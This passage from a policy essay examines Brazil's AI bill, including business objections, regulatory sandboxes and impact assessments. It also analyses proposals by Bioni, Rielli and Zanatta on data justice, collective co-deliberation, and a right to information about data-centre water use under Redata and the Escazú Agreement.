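Not all business groups have opposed the bill. When Gomes presented his final report to the committee, he stressed that it had the support of the banking federation Febraban and of FIESP, the São Paulo industry federation. FIEMG (2025), the Minas Gerais industry federation, argues in its study of the bill that the lack of a specific law creates legal uncertainty. It wants clear rules that encourage innovation without compromising safety or fundamental rights. Zanatta and Rielli could agree with all of that. The disagreement is over how many duties the rules can place on a company before they begin to discourage it from using AI at all.

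Senator Marcos Rogério made the most direct case about bureaucracy, proposing to delete the remaining protections for workers because he thought they would create too many rules and slow the adoption of AI. Gomes rejected the amendment. An amendment to remove the preliminary assessment also failed. According to a supplementary report from the Senado Federal (2024), Senator Laércio Oliveira wanted business confederations to have three seats in the SIA so that the regulators could draw on their knowledge.

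A different complaint is that the bill will not give companies the predictability they most want from it. An article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned that a law meant to make the rules predictable could make them less so if the Chamber kept the text as it was. This concern has some basis, because the authorities could add to the list of high-risk uses and many procedures would depend on later regulations. The flexibility that Zanatta and Rielli consider crucial creates uncertainty for a company deciding whether to build a product.

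The two answer the worry about innovation by pointing out that the bill does not cover research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, as long as the work respects consumer, environmental and data protection law. They also point to its regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can try out a system for a limited time, under an agreed plan, while the regulator suspends some of its rules. Start-ups and other small firms would get priority access. Because duties depend on risk, the law can also impose lighter duties on small businesses.

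These measures would help a small firm most while it is still developing its product. A start-up that sold hiring software to the shop chain would leave the sandbox and have to prepare an impact assessment, as a large company would. Zanatta and Rielli do not estimate what an assessment would cost. Letting companies choose their own method should keep the cost down for simple systems, and the firm could save some work by preparing the assessment together with the data protection report that the LGPD may require.

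They answer the fear of an overbearing new agency by saying that each industry would keep the regulator it knows. One proposal in the September 2025 submission conflicts with that answer, because it would stop sectoral regulators from making their own rules on how to carry out impact assessments. A single procedure might well suit a company that sells to both banks and hospitals, but it would also move power from the sectoral regulators to the centre, which many businesses had hoped to avoid.

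## Data justice, collective rights and data centres

Two months after the Senate passed the AI bill, Bioni, Rielli and Zanatta (2025) set out a much broader programme in *Beyond Digital Rights*. They want a "fair information ecosystem", in which policy on data, platforms, AI, labour and the environment serves the single goal of social justice. The short essay is closer to a manifesto than a study, and it does not separate Rielli's ideas from her co-authors'. In November 2025 the three returned to the environmental part in an article on data centres and called for a specific legal right.

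### One ecosystem instead of separate campaigns

Digital rights groups tend to specialise in subjects such as privacy, free expression or AI. Bioni and colleagues think this work is still needed, but that specialists overlook a shared cause of the problems they work on, which is the power that companies and states gain from data and platforms. Suppose one company collects people's data, decides which posts they see and trains an AI system on the data and the posts. A privacy group, a free speech group and an AI group could each win a case against the company without reducing its power.

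A specialised campaign has the advantage of a single goal, though, while a wider programme has to choose between conflicting goals. For example, forcing a dominant platform to share data with smaller rivals could help competition but would also give more companies access to personal data. The three do not discuss such conflicts.

They count infrastructure, labour and natural resources as part of digital policy because every digital service depends on them. They reject the 1990s idea that the internet is separate from the material world, and would drop the words "cyberspace" and "cloud computing". A file in the "cloud" is stored on a machine in a building that uses electricity and often water. The three would rather revive the principles of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit of the early 2000s, which recognised human dignity and environmental protection.

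They also reject the belief that an unregulated digital economy brings innovation and competition. They argue that laws giving platforms broad immunity had the opposite result, with a few firms coming to dominate and newcomers to AI unable to match their data and computing power. The essay gives no figures to support this. It also leaves out a benefit of immunity, which is that platforms have less reason to delete lawful posts when they aren't liable for what users write.

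Their remedy is economic regulation. With Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of 60 civil society organisations, they campaign on mergers that use data to stifle competition and on the gap between tech giants and smaller firms in fields such as education and finance. Part of what they seek may become law. On 3 December 2026 the Chamber passed a digital markets bill that would create a new office in Cade, Brazil's competition authority, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. Cade could then impose special obligations on the largest platforms. But an existing office would keep reviewing market concentration, so the bill may change little about mergers. The Senate must still approve it.

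The three also want creators to be able to refuse the use of their works in AI training, and to be paid fairly when companies do use them. This demand fits awkwardly with the rest of their programme because it gives each rights holder something to sell, while elsewhere they criticise policies that treat people as individual economic agents. Milton Nascimento, Marisa Monte and Caetano Veloso, who are among Brazil's best-known musicians, had signed an open letter asking the Senate for such protections.

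Bioni and colleagues want civil society organisations to be able to sue on behalf of groups harmed by automated decisions, and they want courts to remain open to people alongside the data protection authority. Collective lawsuits fit these harms better than individual ones. A rejected job applicant sees only her own result, and her loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit, but an association that gathers 500 rejections might find a pattern of discrimination. Brazil already allows associations to bring some lawsuits of this kind, and Bioni and colleagues do not specify what new powers associations would need.

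### Informational co-deliberation

The most original idea in the essay is "informational co-deliberation", in which groups would discuss in public how organisations may use their data and who should benefit. The essay contrasts this with informational self-determination, one of the LGPD's stated foundations, under which each person controls the use of their own data. It argues that this older idea assumes an abstract, rational individual who weighs up each offer. Co-deliberation is close to Zanatta's earlier work on collective data protection, so he may have contributed most to it.

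The three think co-deliberation matters especially for digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity or payments. Suppose a city wants to combine residents' health and transport records. If it relies on consent, each resident can accept or refuse the terms but not negotiate them, and a resident who refuses may lose a useful service. Refusing may not protect her either, because her neighbours' records could reveal a lot about illness in her street. With co-deliberation, residents would settle the terms before the system started. They might let the city use the data to plan bus routes to clinics but forbid it to sell the data to insurers.

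Co-deliberation would also give the people affected a part in the balancing test for legitimate interest, which the organisation that wants the data currently carries out itself.

However, the essay has only a paragraph on the idea and does not explain who would speak for a community. A village may have a recognised council, but the users of a delivery app may never have met. A residents' association is an easy choice, but it might represent homeowners better than tenants, or long-time residents better than newcomers. The organisers would need a way to choose representatives, and whoever designed it would influence the result.

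Dissenters are a harder problem, because someone with a stigmatised illness has a strong reason to refuse to share their health records even if most residents agree to share theirs. Bioni and colleagues write of a "shift" away from self-determination and do not mention a personal veto. The idea is easier to defend as an addition to individual rights, where the group limits what an organisation may do and each member keeps the right to refuse. The group could still forbid a use of data, but its power to approve one would be weaker.

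A company also needs a reason to follow a group's decision. A city can write residents' terms into its contracts, but a foreign app company could hold a consultation and ignore the result. Collective lawsuits would help only if the law gave the group's decision some force, because courts can only enforce legal duties. One possible weaker arrangement appears in the digital markets bill, which would give academics and NGOs seats on a council that advises Cade but leave the decisions to Cade's tribunal.

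### The right to ask about a data centre

Brazil hosted COP30, the annual UN climate conference, in November 2025. In *COP30*, Bioni, Rielli and Zanatta contrasted President Lula's praise for forest peoples at the conference with his government's plan to cut taxes for data centres. The government had introduced the plan, known as Redata, two months before the conference. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), companies that received tax relief on equipment had to invest at least 2 per cent of the equipment's value in research and development and reserve at least 10 per cent of their capacity for the Brazilian market. Neither condition would require companies to tell people near a data centre how much water it used.

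Bioni and colleagues also wanted companies to be required to give those people information. They point out that since 2023 Brazil's constitution has required the tax system to promote sustainability, and they argue that people cannot take part in decisions about shared water and energy without knowing the facts. They call the right to this information a "constitutional imperative", which is too strong, because the constitutional rule supports attaching some environmental conditions to a tax break but doesn't specify this one.

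They have better support in the Escazú Agreement, which 24 Latin American and Caribbean states adopted in March 2018 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The treaty provides for free access to environmental information, public participation from the early stages of a project, and access to justice, including free legal help. Specific clauses protect environmental defenders. The three contrast the treaty with environmental impact assessments, which may involve the public but don't have to. Under Escazú, communities hold rights of their own and can request information.

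A treaty is in the first place an agreement between states. Data Privacy Brasil therefore proposed a new chapter of the AI bill that would put a duty directly on companies, one of more than forty changes it suggested to Congress. Suppose a company plans a data centre outside a town that relies on wells:

- A local association that represents collective interests sends the company a petition. Residents do not have to apply one by one.
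- The company must disclose how much water the data centre will use, where the water will come from and how this will affect the town. It might have to explain, for instance, whether it will draw on the same aquifer as the wells and what would happen in a drought.
- The company cannot refuse by calling the figures a trade secret. The three say that this happened with Google in Oregon.
- The association can use the answer to contest the project or seek a remedy for damage.

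The duty would apply even to companies that received no tax relief. It would also avoid some of the difficulties with co-deliberation, because dissenters lose nothing when their neighbours obtain information and the law itself would bind the company. But a right to know is much weaker than a share in the decision. If the association learned that the wells would probably run low, it would have better evidence for a campaign or a lawsuit, but it would not have a veto.

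The article sets no deadline for the company to answer, no penalty for not answering and no way to check the figures. Rielli had good reason to care about such details, because many state courts had never replied to requests from her team at ARTICLE 19.

### Confidentiality and investment

Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. Detailed water data could help a competitor work out a data centre's capacity or cooling technology, and plans of its pipes could help a saboteur. The yearly volume of water used, its source and the local effect of using it reveal much less, and residents need this information to judge the risk to their supply. It is therefore reasonable to bar companies from withholding it as a trade secret.

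Ruling out trade secrecy is harder to justify for everything the proposal might cover. Bioni and colleagues adopt Escazú's broad definition of environmental information, which covers any recorded information about the environment, including health risks, and could include an engineering report on a cooling system. A better rule might require the company to disclose its water use and the effects but let it withhold technical designs and security plans. The new chapter would also be stricter about water than the AI bill is about algorithmic impact assessments, where trade secrecy can limit what the public learns.

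The government also wanted Redata to attract private investment, lower costs, bring back data that Brazilian users store abroad and strengthen the country's digital sovereignty, according to the trade publication Canal Solar. A company that can choose between countries may avoid one where any association can demand documents. Keeping data centres out of Brazil would not necessarily help the environment, because they would use water and electricity elsewhere, and that electricity might come from dirtier sources. Bioni and colleagues themselves stress how much clean energy Brazil has.

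Still, an operator probably measures its water use already, and reporting a few figures costs little compared with a large tax cut. ANI's *Brazil Approves R$7 Billion Tax Breaks to Lure Global Data Centre Investments* reports that, when the Chamber approved the incentives, they were expected to cost the state 5.2 billion reais in 2026 alone. The public can fairly ask for information in return. This argument doesn't apply to companies without tax relief, so the case for requiring them to report has to rest on their use of a shared resource.

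### From praise for the bill to a new chapter

In February 2025, Bioni and colleagues wrote that Brazil's approach to AI, which combines rights with levels of risk, "inherently incorporates" environmental concerns. They mentioned the water and energy that AI consumes and the harm to marginalised communities. By November, they were asking Congress for a new chapter on these concerns.

The two positions are compatible if the first refers to the bill's principles and the second to enforceable duties. But Zanatta and Rielli had rejected a law that only set out principles in December 2024, and a Senate committee had since removed the requirement that generative AI developers reduce environmental risks. By their own standard, the February essay was too generous. The purpose of each text probably explains some of the difference. The essay presents Brazil as an example for international debates,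 while the article calls on Brazil's government and Congress to do more. Redata had also made the problem more urgent.

### Redata, the chapter and Escazú since 2025

The government had created Redata by provisional measure, which takes effect at once but expires unless Congress approves it in time. The measure expired on 25 February 2026. Congress then passed a replacement bill, which Lula signed as Law 15,504 on 15 September, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil*. Companies must meet sustainability criteria and get all their electricity from renewable or low-emission sources. They can avoid the 10 per cent domestic quota by investing more in research. The Chamber's summary of the law lists no right for residents to request information. MLex's *Brazil approves data center bill with tax incentives for foreign firms* (2026)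 reports that when the Senate approved the bill, critics called its environmental safeguards vague and feared for the territories of Indigenous peoples, riverside populations and Quilombola communities, which descend from people who escaped slavery.

The proposed chapter has no legal force because the Chamber has yet to vote on the AI bill. The government still listed the bill among its priorities for the end of the year, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026). Aguinaldo Ribeiro in the Chamber and Eduardo Gomes in the Senate were rapporteurs for both the AI bill and the Redata bill, as Câmara dos Deputados and BNamericas' *From batteries to underground data centers* show. Congress finished work on the tax cuts within months but has not passed the AI bill, which could have included the information right.

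Brazil has not ratified Escazú either, although the three wrote in 2025 that it was on track to do so. Brazil signed the treaty in 2018, but the government did not send it to Congress until May 2023. The Chamber has since approved it. The full Senate was due to vote on 10 November 2026, but postponed the vote at the request of Senator Tereza Cristina, who wanted closer study, according to Senado Notícias' *Adesão do Brasil a acordo contra crimes ambientais será analisada pela CRE* (2026). A week later, the foreign relations committee approved hearings without setting a date. One hearing will examine the treaty's effects on farming, industry, environmental licensing and the protection of business information, according to Senado Notícias' *Indústria e acordo ambiental serão temas de audiências na CRE* (2026).
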